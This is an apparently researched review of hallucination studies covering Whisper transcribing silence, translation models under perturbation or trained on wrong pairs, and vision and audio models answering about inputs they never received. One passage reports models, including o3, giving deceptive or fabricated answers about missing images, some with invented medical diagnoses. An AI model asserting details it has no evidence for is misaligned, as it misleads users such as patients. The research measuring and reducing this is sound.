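Researchers test speech recognition models on recordings that contain no speech. Any words in the transcript are then invented, so nobody has to judge whether a doubtful phrase was misrecognized speech. Researchers also test image models by asking about images they haven't supplied. In translation, they slightly change the source sentence and check whether the output still resembles a translation of it.

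A recording without speech still gives the recogniser information, because silence is strong evidence that the transcript should be empty. When Whisper writes "thank you" over silence, it may have a very strong prior for the phrase, or it may never have learned that silence should produce no text, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

### Whisper on 300,000 recordings without speech

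In a 2025 study, Barański and colleagues assembled 301,317 files, most of them from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube clips. They removed files whose labels mentioned speech, other voices, singing or music, and added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. They set Whisper large-v3 to English and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these invented outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The ten most common outputs made up just over half. Some are credits from video subtitles, such as "subtitles by the amara org community", which suggests that Whisper learned them from its training transcripts.

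Whisper invented 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 appeared only once. Those that appeared once made up about a third of the total, counting repeats.

The type of sound made only a modest difference. Whisper wrote text for 31% of environmental and background sounds and 49% of sounds with an ambiguous source, with the other categories in between. Animal noises led to more looping, often with words like "woof". "Meow" made up 0.5% of all the invented text. Subtitles sometimes describe sounds in words, so a few of these outputs may describe the audio, although nobody said them.

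### The effect of length

Barański and colleagues then took 200 of the files and cut or joined them to produce recordings of set lengths.

| Length | Recordings with invented text | Share of inventions among the 30 commonest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

Whisper fabricated text most often for very short and very long recordings, and most of that text was stock phrases. When a recording's length was changed, only 18% to 31% of the fabrications matched Whisper's output for the original file, so the sound alone doesn't determine the text.

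The rates are hard to generalise. At their original lengths, these 200 files produced text 70.5% of the time, far above the 40.3% for the full collection. The low rate at 10 seconds also conflicts with another experiment in the same paper, whose results imply an average rate of about 41% for 8,272 unedited AudioSet clips of that length. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but cutting and joining the recordings may have changed more than their length.

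Whisper also pads any clip shorter than its 30-second window, so a one-second recording reaches the model as one second of sound followed by 29 seconds of padding. Changing the length of a clip within that window therefore changes both the amount of sound and the amount of padding.

### Adding noise or silence to speech

Barański and colleagues separated the effect of pauses from that of everything else about a speaker, which the audits of real recordings couldn't do. They took 80 speech clips, averaging 10 seconds, that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added non-speech sounds before the speech, after it or both, producing 416,000 files.

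With one second of added sound, the detected hallucination rate was 0.3%. It rose to 11.9% with 10 seconds, 27.8% with 20 and 44.5% with 30. Playing noise over the speech as well made little difference. Since the words were the same throughout, the increase is good evidence that long stretches of non-speech cause Whisper to fabricate text. The true rates may be higher, because the method detected only loops and listed phrases.

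Part of the increase probably occurs because Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. A 10-second clip followed by 30 seconds of noise extends into a second window, which contains only noise. Transcribing that window is the same task as in the tests without speech.

Short pauses seem to matter much less. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Husein Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone (the faint background sound of an empty room) to each side of 6,267 spoken phrases. The share that Whisper large-v3 transcribed successfully fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%. In the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, segments from speakers with aphasia averaged about six seconds without detectable speech, often in the middle of what the person was saying. Neither experiment reproduces those pauses, but together they are consistent with the weak link the audit found between pauses and fabrication.

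Adding silence also led to different kinds of hallucination than adding sounds. Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations in 17.1% of files with added pure silence and 21.1% of files with added sounds. With silence, two-thirds of the detected cases contained a listed phrase and a third contained a loop. With sounds, about a fifth contained a listed phrase and four-fifths contained a loop.

### Searching harder for the best transcript

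Greedy decoding can produce a poor transcript because it never changes an earlier word. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and continues with the ones that have the highest overall probability. If fabrications came from bad early choices, keeping more candidates should reduce them.

Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations more often with more than one candidate. On speech with sounds added around it, the rate was 19.5% of files with one candidate, 28.0% with three and 28.2% with five. When noise also overlapped the speech, the rate with five candidates was 37.4%.

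The reported figures imply that, for speech without overlapping noise, loops stayed at about 15% of files while listed phrases tripled from 5% to 15%, so the added hallucinations were mostly stock phrases. This suggests that Whisper gives these phrases a high probability as complete texts, so a better search finds them more often.

### Removing silence and filtering phrases

If non-speech causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to run a voice activity detector (VAD) first and give Whisper only the parts that contain speech. Barański and colleagues compared two such detectors with other remedies, using new sounds:

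| Treatment | Detected hallucinations | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's option to skip silence over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Loop removal and phrase filter | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD, loop removal and phrase filter | 0.0% | 6.5% |

On its own, Whisper made more errors than there were words in the reference transcripts, even though the researchers had chosen speech that it could transcribe. Silero, a voice activity detector, removed most of these errors. WebRTC, another detector, was much less effective, so the benefit depends on the quality of the detector.

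The phrase filter deletes loops and any text on a list of known hallucinations. The researchers used the same two checks to detect hallucinations, so the detected rate after filtering had to be 0.0%. The 17.1% word error rate (WER) is more informative because it includes errors the filter did not remove.

To avoid deleting real speech, Barański and colleagues kept a phrase on the list only if it had appeared more than four times in their recordings without speech and was improbable in ordinary English. This took "thank you", the most common hallucination, off the list because people often say it.

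Zolkepli compared Whisper's output with a longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. For real clips in which the Silero VAD detected no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a listed phrase, compared with about a fifth for clips from the same source that contained speech. A match is therefore better evidence of fabrication when a VAD also detects no speech.

These tests favour VADs, because the speech was clear and the added sounds contained no voices. A VAD might cut out quiet or slurred speech, and it can't stop Whisper from inventing words during a passage that contains speech. Other remedies retrain the recogniser or alter its internal activations.

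### Why published rates differ

Zolkepli found much higher rates than Barański and colleagues for the same version of Whisper:

| Recordings | Study | Outputs with words | Any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301,317 sounds, noise and silence | Barański and colleagues | 40.3% | Not reported |
| 42 clips of room tone | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* | 61.9% | 100% |
| 1,168 non-speech sounds | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* | 89.9% | 100% |
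| 600 pieces of music | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* | 97.0% | 100% |

One difference is whether studies count a lone full stop as a hallucination. Whisper large-v3 wrote at least one character for every room-tone clip, but words for only 61.9%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* attributes differences of more than tenfold in published rates to this choice, but the biggest gap in its own results for OpenAI's models is less than twofold (59.5% versus 100%). Both studies' main figures exclude punctuation, so this choice can't explain why they disagree.

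Decoding settings are a more likely reason. Barański and colleagues kept most of Whisper's defaults, which include its no-speech test. Zolkepli used greedy decoding without temperature fallback, in which Whisper retries a suspicious segment with more randomness. Zolkepli doesn't say whether the no-speech test was on, but it was probably off, since every clip produced some output. Many companies may run Whisper with similar settings. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, software for running models in production, offers none of Whisper's usual thresholds.

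The recordings also differ. The music may include singing, so some of the transcribed words could be real lyrics. There are 42 room-tone clips, one for each combination of six noise levels and seven durations, so a single clip changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

All three OpenAI models in the benchmark produced words for every one of 4,421 real clips in which a voice activity detector (VAD) found no speech. A very high rate was almost certain, because Zolkepli had collected such clips by searching for cases where a model produced words without speech. The result does show that the three models tend to fail on the same clips.

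A low rate can also be misleading, because the model may be missing real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it successfully transcribed just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less without learning to recognise silence.

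### Adding one word to a source sentence

Translation researchers ran an experiment of this kind before Whisper existed. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described a way to provoke translations that are "completely untethered from the source material". Later papers usually cite it as the work of Katherine Lee and colleagues.

The researchers start with a sentence that the system translates acceptably, insert one extra token and translate it again. If the two translations have almost no words in common, the second counts as a hallucination.

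This is a controlled comparison, since nearly all of the source stays the same. The system could already translate the sentence, so a lack of vocabulary or grammar can't easily explain the failure. Unlike in tests with silence, where there is nothing to transcribe, the information is still in the source, but the system stops using it properly.

The comparison can produce false alarms because two good translations can use different words, and some insertions, such as "not", should change the meaning. Requiring almost no overlap avoids most of these false alarms but misses translations that are only partly invented. The result also depends on how many tokens and positions the researchers try. If one insertion out of hundreds breaks a translation, the sentence is vulnerable, but a user may never type that word in that place.

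Raunak and colleagues sensibly count hallucinations under perturbation separately from natural ones. Researchers have since used perturbation to produce matched pairs of good and hallucinated translations and compare what happens inside the model. Warning signs found this way also helped detect natural hallucinations in English–Chinese and German–English translations. The two categories therefore share at least some features, although their rates can't be compared.

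*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* uses altered clips as a similar test for speech. However, a change of pitch or speed can affect the whole recording rather than one point, as an inserted token does in a sentence.

### Predictions with and without the image

Running a caption model without its image makes it possible to estimate the language-model prior directly. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to investigate whether invented objects come from the part of the model that processes the image or the part that writes the text. In one example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs. LLaVA-1.5 gives the number as seven, both with and without the picture.

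They compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the image, p_m, and without it, p_u. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p_m ‖ p_u) = Σ p_m(w) × log(p_m(w) / p_u(w))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w. It is zero if the image makes no difference to the prediction. On POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, the divergence averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated. The model's wrong answers were therefore closer to what it would have predicted from the text alone.

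Ren and colleagues also tested whether the image encoder had detected the objects. They compared its representation of each picture with its representation of the phrase "A photo of a [object]". This test gave the right answer to 83% of the questions that LLaVA had got wrong. They concluded that the encoder usually detects the objects correctly and that the decoder's prior causes the errors.

This second result doesn't show that the encoder could detect that an invented object was absent. The test had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. If "present" is the positive class, as is usual for POPE, these figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the questions and that the test classified it as present in about 96%. It correctly rejected only about 15% of absent objects. Most of LLaVA's errors here were missed objects, and the encoder also did badly on the invented ones.

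To test the prior's effect more directly, they reduced its influence while the model was running. Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the model's scores for each token are called logits. Writing l_m for the logits with the image and l_u for those without it, NoLan uses

l = l_m + α (l_m − l_u)

With α = 1, this becomes 2l_m − l_u. For example, if the logits for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.8 with the image and 1.5 and 0.5 without it, the adjusted values are 2.5 and 3.1, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The image had made "no" more likely than it was from the text alone, but not by enough to overcome the text-only bias toward "yes".

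A second version sets α separately for each token, making it larger when the two predictions are similar. On the adversarial questions about COCO images, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 83.8%. It also did better than ordinary decoding with Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP in every version of POPE that Ren and colleagues report.

These gains are better evidence than the divergences that the prior contributes to the errors, because they result from changing the prior's influence. But some of the improvement could come from reduced randomness, since the comparison method sampled answers according to their probabilities, and the formula tends to make sampling less random as well as weakening the prior. Weakening the prior can also make results worse, as when InstructBLIP's score for counting objects on another benchmark, MME, fell from 75.3 to 65.0.

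*TAD* (2026) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about sound. Instead of removing an image, it replaces the recording with one of the same length that is all zeros. The aim is to stop a model from reporting sounds that aren't in the original recording.

### Questions about images that nobody supplied

NoLan removes the image to correct the model's answer. Other researchers have asked models about missing images and recorded the models' answers. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", across 20 categories and sent them to models without images. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing.

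Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did this in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions that are common in benchmark tests, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose non-existent medical images of several types. It diagnosed disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Common diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer.

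Asking about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, and asking about the type of fracture implies that there is one. The model might be following the user's premise as well as its own prior, whereas a silent recording contains no such premise.

OpenAI reports a very different result in its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests. When OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about charts, an older model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, while GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing information, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

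The low rate is good evidence that training can reduce this behaviour, but the test closely resembled the training. Asadi and colleagues used more varied questions and included versions of GPT-5 with reasoning turned off, which may explain why they found a much higher rate.

Models can also answer questions about images correctly when the images are missing, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. The researchers didn't subtract lucky guesses, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. On one benchmark, where every question has a yes-or-no answer, a model that scores 70% with images would score about 50% by guessing without them, which is about 71% of its usual accuracy.

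GPT-5.1 did worse on the MMMU-Pro benchmark when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. With this prompt, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subject categories and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaves differently when it proceeds as though it has an image. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the instruction to guess may have made the model reason less carefully.

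### Sounds that nobody recorded

Models that answer questions about audio make similar errors. *HalluAudio* (2026) found that many such models wrote fluent transcripts for audio with no intelligible speech, although the output of some expressed uncertainty. *MECAT* (2025) gives examples from two recordings without speech. MiMo-Audio described a male voice saying "Thank you", and Step-Audio 2 mini reported the words "Oh no, I'm sorry." Three versions of Gemini correctly reported no speech.

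Two recordings are too few to estimate a rate, but the phrases they produced, "Thank you" and "I'm sorry", are both among Whisper's most common hallucinations. Different models may produce them because they are common in transcripts generally, not because of anything unusual in Whisper's training.

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, muted videos of accidents, such as people slipping or objects breaking, and tested whether six models detected the silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 13.4% of clips and Qwen3-Omni in none. The best model, Ming-flash-omni-2.0, did so in 54.9%. Five of the six were right at least 95% of the time when the original sound was present, but a model that always reports sound would get those clips right too.

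When Wen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with one from another video, the models detected the mismatch in 4.9% to 37.3% of clips. The models still had the images, so a model that reports a thud when someone falls off a skateboard may be inferring the sound from them. The model has still fabricated a sound that isn't in the soundtrack, but the error may not come only from the language-model prior.

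### From empty inputs to ordinary ones

Barański and colleagues' rate of 40.3% is far above the roughly 1% that Koenecke and colleagues found for real speech. Zolkepli also found large differences between collections of recordings when searching them for loops and for words where a VAD found no speech. The search flagged 54.7% of AudioSet clips but only 0.41% of GigaSpeech clips. GigaSpeech also includes YouTube audio, but its segments are cut to contain speech. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on how much non-speech audio reaches the recogniser.

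For images, the best evidence on whether the results carry over comes from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026). The study paired each of 1,000 questions with the correct image, a black image, a different image from the same subject area and an image from another area. Without the correct image, ten openly available models answered as though they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge classified answers this way more readily than human annotators did.

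Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves this behaviour unchecked. The usual training examples contain a question, its image and the right answer, so the model never learns what to write when the image is missing. They suggest that it then acts as though it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

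The sum is over possible images. A question about a fracture usually comes with an X-ray that shows one, so the model describes a fracture. The first part of the argument follows from how the model is trained, but the averaging is an assumption. The argument also means that a model could fabricate an answer for every blank image and still use real images well.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the image was blank or wrong. These are the shares of answers that the judge called mirages, averaged over four training runs:

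| Image shown | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another subject area | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Different image from the same area | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Training almost eliminated the problem for black images but reduced it much less for wrong images of the right kind. The model also declined more often when it had the correct image, 14.8% of the time after training compared with 2.6% before.

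In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained the model only on correct and black images. It stopped fabricating on black images completely, but its fabrication rate on wrong images from the same area was 91.6%, compared with 37.2% for the original model. A model can therefore pass the blank-image test while failing badly on other inputs. The full training also barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of how well models rely on images that are present (56.2% before and 56.7% after).

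When a model is given the correct image, its answer alone doesn't show whether it used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without the image, and treats the resulting label only as a proxy. If the model says that a banana is yellow in both cases, it may not have used the image, or it may have used it and the banana was in fact yellow.

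## How training data teach a model to invent text

Whisper can transcribe silence as thanks or subtitle credits. The simplest explanation is that its training data contained many such captions for moments when nobody was speaking.

Training adjusts a model to make each transcript in the data more probable given its recording. When the model can't tell recordings apart, it does best by giving each transcript a probability equal to its frequency among them. Suppose 1,000 silent windows have captions, of which 300 read "thanks for watching" and the other 700 are all different. The model should give that phrase a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.001. "Thanks for watching" becomes by far the most probable text for silence, even though most of the captions were something else.

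Radford and colleagues collected Whisper's training data from the web, where transcripts are likely to differ from the audio. They cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it. After training an initial model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. They removed the bad sources they identified, but they don't estimate how many wrong pairs remained. Broadcasters also deliberately condense sentences and change tenses in subtitles, as *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) notes.

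During development, Whisper often guessed the names of speakers and was almost always wrong. Many of its training transcripts named the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. The behaviour disappeared after Radford and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Whisper on transcripts without speaker names, which is good evidence that it had learned to invent text from its training transcripts.

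Whisper learned to output a no-speech token for silence, at the point where it would otherwise predict the language. If a user has already set the language to English, as Barański and colleagues did, Whisper skips this prediction. In its training examples, text would nearly always have followed a language token. This may be why Whisper so rarely produces an empty transcript, but Radford and colleagues didn't test the idea.

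### Four kinds of wrong pairs

To test the effect of mismatched pairs, Raunak and colleagues trained translation models on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs plus 21,000 pairs in which the translation had nothing to do with the source. The mismatched pairs followed one of four patterns, depending on whether the sources, the translations, both or neither came from a small set of sentences repeated 1,000 times.

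They then had each model translate 21 German sentences similar to those in the wrong pairs and checked the output by hand. They also scored the models on an ordinary test set using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Wrong pairs added | Hallucinations (of 21) | Loops | Copies of a training sentence | BLEU on ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 |
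| Different sources, different translations | 7 | 0 | 0 | 33.8 |
| Different sources, repeated translations | 9 | 1 | 8 | 33.3 |
| Repeated sources, different translations | Not reported | 16 | 0 | 34.0 |
| Repeated sources, each with the same translation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 33.9 |

The model in the last row had memorised all 21 wrong translations and reproduced them exactly.

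The phrase "thanks for watching" can accompany many different sounds. Its closest match in translation data is a sentence that repeatedly appears as the translation of different source sentences. The model trained on these repeated translations often copied one of them in full. Given a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation, which it had never seen in training, it wrote that a football player had never experienced such a victory.

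The wrong pairs hardly affected ordinary test scores. The models still translated normal sentences well and failed mainly on the kind of sentence that had been paired with wrong translations in training. Similarly, Whisper transcribes clear speech accurately but invents text for recordings without speech.

The test used only 21 sentences, and the effect was weaker from English into German. In that direction, the model trained on repeated translations hallucinated twice, and the one trained on repeated sources produced looping text ten times. Raunak and colleagues suggest that repeated sources make the decoder unstable because it must produce different text from the same encoding, but they didn't check this by examining the model's internals.

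Frieske and Shi used the same four patterns in speech recognition, adding 10,000 or 20,000 wrong pairs to about 104,000 audiobook clips. Here too, a recogniser trained on different recordings paired with repeated transcripts copied those transcripts into its output. With 10,000 wrong pairs, hallucinations made up 8% of its test output, against 1–2% for those trained on the other patterns. Its WER rose to 27.4%, so an ordinary test revealed the damage in this case.

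The two studies found different causes of loops. In translation, loops came from source sentences that were repeated with different translations, but in speech they came mainly from repeating the same wrong pairs. The results for Whisper don't fit the translation pattern well either. Pure silence recurs with many different captions, so by that pattern it should cause the most looping, but Barański and colleagues found more stock phrases when they added silence and more loops when they added sounds.

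### Memorised sentences

A model can learn a wrong pair only by memorising it, because nothing in the source predicts the translation. Raunak and colleagues also investigated whether memorised sentences are easier to disrupt. They trained ten models on different random subsets of the data and calculated a memorisation value for each sentence pair:

memorisation = average translation quality when the pair was in the training data − average quality when it was not

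A high value means that the models translated the sentence well only if it was in their training data. Raunak and colleagues took the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random others, then inserted one of 30 common words at the start of each. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others.

This helps explain why a single extra word can ruin a translation. If the model has memorised a sentence whole, the altered version may no longer trigger the stored translation, and the model may have no other way to translate the sentence. The size of the gap depends on the measure of quality, though. The main result used overlap between short sequences of letters. When only exact matches with the reference counted as good, the gap shrank to 8 sentences against 4.

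The memorised sentences were also unusual. Some contained arithmetic, and one was just "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Sentences like these might be fragile because they are strange, not because the model memorised them.

### Learning from correct text only

Translation models can also hallucinate often when nobody has added wrong pairs. In normal training, a model predicts each word from the source and the correct words before it. The training loss for one sentence is

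loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the source and y₍<t₎ is the correct translation up to word t. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this difference exposure bias. A model that has always received correct text may rely on it too much and continue from an early mistake as though it were right.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models only on medical texts. They tested the models on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Bilingual annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but inadequate. The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical texts and 33–35% on the unfamiliar ones.

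One German sentence from the Koran is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. It seems to have recognized the prohibition and then continued with the medical text most familiar from its training data.

To see how this happens, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, it gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were about the same, so once the model had made a wrong start, it could easily go on to finish an unrelated sentence.

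They then continued training with a method that lets the model learn from its own output. For each source sentence, the model generates four candidate translations ỹ, and training reduces their expected error:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here Δ is one minus the BLEU score of the candidate against the correct translation y. This extra training cut hallucinations on unfamiliar texts from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. The annotators assessed 500 translations per system, and both reductions were statistically significant.

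Exposure bias therefore seems to be a real but limited cause. At least three-quarters of the hallucinations remained with the new method. Some of the improvement could also have come from the method's use of rewards for whole sentences instead of single words. The change from medical to unfamiliar text had a far larger effect.

The results also explain why considering more candidate texts in search of a probable output can make the output worse, as it did for Whisper. Before the extra training, 27–28% of translations were hallucinations with one candidate, compared with 37–39% with 50. A larger search is more likely to keep a wrong opening that scores badly at first but catches up later.

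### Training on recordings without speech

For speech recognisers, a recording without speech is an unfamiliar input if the training data contained only speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that this is common, because people who build speech datasets cut the audio to the parts where someone talks. Zolkepli's search for loops and for words written over non-speech, which covered 8,000 clips from each collection, shows how much this hides:

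| Collection | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|
| AudioSet (YouTube sounds, not cut to speech) | 54.70% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphones) | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech) | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 (business calls) | 0.39% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 0.05% |

A developer who tests only on collections like the last three would see very few failures. Such collections would also provide very few training examples in which the correct transcript is empty.

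The obvious remedy is to add non-speech recordings with empty transcripts to the training data. Some developers already do this, including those of the Malay version of Whisper that missed a lot of real speech in Zolkepli's benchmark. Zolkepli argues that such training also needs recordings in which someone actually says "thanks for watching".

Zolkepli created the clips from a list of 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice, used speech synthesisers to read them aloud, and discarded clips that were unintelligible to a speech recogniser. This produced 22,845 clips for training and others for testing.

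He then fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 with 33 settings, each with and without the spoken phrases. Both versions included the same 27,868 clips with an empty transcript, along with some ordinary speech. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and used 16,000 clips.

In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of real non-speech clips for which Whisper invented words. The median change was a fall of 11.8 percentage points. The share of spoken test phrases that Whisper recovered rose in 32 pairs, with a median change of 18.6 points.

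Most runs trained without the spoken phrases did poorly on both non-speech clips and the phrases themselves. In the 30 pairs where both versions kept their accuracy on English audiobooks, the versions without the phrases invented words on 80–98% of the non-speech clips and recovered 54–60% of the spoken phrases, down from 69.8% for the original model.

The model that Zolkepli considers the best used the phrases, and the table compares it with others:

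| Model | Non-speech clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered | WER, English audiobooks | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Best model, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Same settings, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Quietest model, without phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |

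On recordings of room tone, the best model invented words for one of 42 clips, compared with 26 for the original. But it belongs to one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases increased fabrication on real non-speech clips, in this case from 15.0% to 47.8%. It still ranks best overall because the version without the phrases lost a great deal of real speech.

The 33 comparisons are good evidence that Whisper needs examples of speech as well as silence. Including the phrases cut empty transcripts from 77% of the training clips to 47%, so each run would have included about 7,500 empty transcripts instead of 12,300. Yet most of these runs produced less text over non-speech, which more exposure to silence can't explain.

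The experiment doesn't show that the phrases have to be ones Whisper invents. Zolkepli didn't run the fairest control, which would replace them with the same number of other spoken phrases in the same languages and synthetic voices. The test for recovering phrases also used synthetic speech, so some of the improvement could come from the model adapting to the synthesisers' voices.

Even the best model still invented words on nearly half of the real non-speech clips. Loops on those clips were already rare, and adding the phrases reduced them in only 6 of the 33 pairs. Every fine-tuned model did worse than the original across the 58 languages, a decline that mostly did not show up in the English test. The runs were short, so longer training might reduce this damage or make it worse.

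The results also depended on which parts of Whisper the training could change. With the phrases included, Zolkepli compared 15 runs that adjusted only the attention layers with 15 that also adjusted the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The second group invented less in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13.3 points. He concludes that the ability to stop depends on the feed-forward layers, but a system called Calm-Whisper greatly reduced fabrication by fine-tuning just three attention heads.

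### Whether Whisper's students inherit the habit

Developers often use a large model to transcribe recordings, then train another model, the student, on the transcripts. This process is called distillation. Zolkepli argues that Whisper's students inherit its tendency to invent text even when developers remove the invented transcripts first, because a student can't learn to avoid errors that are missing from its training data.

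In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset with about 643,000 hours of speech in 25 European languages. They used a voice activity detector to find speech, had Whisper transcribe it, and discarded transcripts with loops, an unusual amount of text for the length of the audio, or phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "Thank you very much" and a French subtitle credit. The filters kept 61% of the original hours. They report that models trained on the filtered data match the word error rate of others trained on much more data, but they did not measure fabrication.

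*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* doesn't test any model trained on Granary either, so its claim about inheritance is still a hypothesis. The argument also combines two separate problems, copied failures and a lack of empty transcripts. A student trained from scratch on only correct transcripts can't copy failures absent from its data. It may still invent text over silence because its data include no empty transcripts, but a model trained on human transcripts of the same clips would have that gap too.

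Filters miss some errors, and evidence from translation suggests that these can spread. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate the source side of the 160,000 training sentence pairs, as a developer would for distillation. An automatic detector found 41 likely hallucinations in the original human translations, 120 in the output of a model trained without added errors, and 688 in the output of the model trained on repeated wrong translations.

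Raunak and colleagues found a similar pattern in back-translation, in which a model creates extra training pairs by translating target-language text into the source language. From a million English sentences, the model trained on repeated wrong translations produced 7,280 likely hallucinations, and the model trained on wrong pairs that were all different produced 5,009. The models trained on repeated sources produced only 3 and 12. The detector mainly found unrelated sentences that had received the same translation, so it missed most loops of repeated words. They didn't train student models on any of this output.

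In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained a large teacher model on human translations and a smaller student model on the teacher's output, for five translation directions. They compared the student with a baseline model of the same size trained directly on the human translations.

On average, the students looped 31% more often than the baselines and produced 14% more detached hallucinations. Both problems were still rare. From English into German, for example, loops rose from 0.014% to 0.021% of translations. Loops did not increase from Polish into English. The students also translated better overall, so a developer looking only at average quality would have preferred them.

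Dankers and Raunak fine-tuned each teacher for just 200 steps on sentences that it already translated confidently and almost exactly, then trained new students on its output. The students' looping rate fell by 59%, but it rose by about 10% when the teachers were fine-tuned on random sentences instead. This supports Zolkepli's recommendation to fix Whisper itself, at least for developers who plan to distil it.

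The best evidence on an actual student of Whisper points the other way. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, copied Whisper large-v2's encoder and two of its 32 decoder layers, then trained those two layers on Whisper's transcripts. They had human or other existing transcripts for the same audio and discarded any pair where the two differed by more than 10%. On four collections of long recordings, they compared the student with its teacher:

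| Model | Repeated five-word sequences | Inserted words | Substituted words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Distil-Whisper | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 11.6% |

Distil-Whisper repeated itself less and added fewer words than Whisper, although it got more words wrong. Its small decoder may have a weaker language-model prior, as Guerreiro and colleagues suggested for the translation model SMaLL100, or the strict filter may have helped. But insertions and repetitions are only rough signs of fabrication, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't test recordings without speech. Distil-Whisper also started from Whisper's weights, so some of its behaviour may come from those weights rather than from the transcripts.

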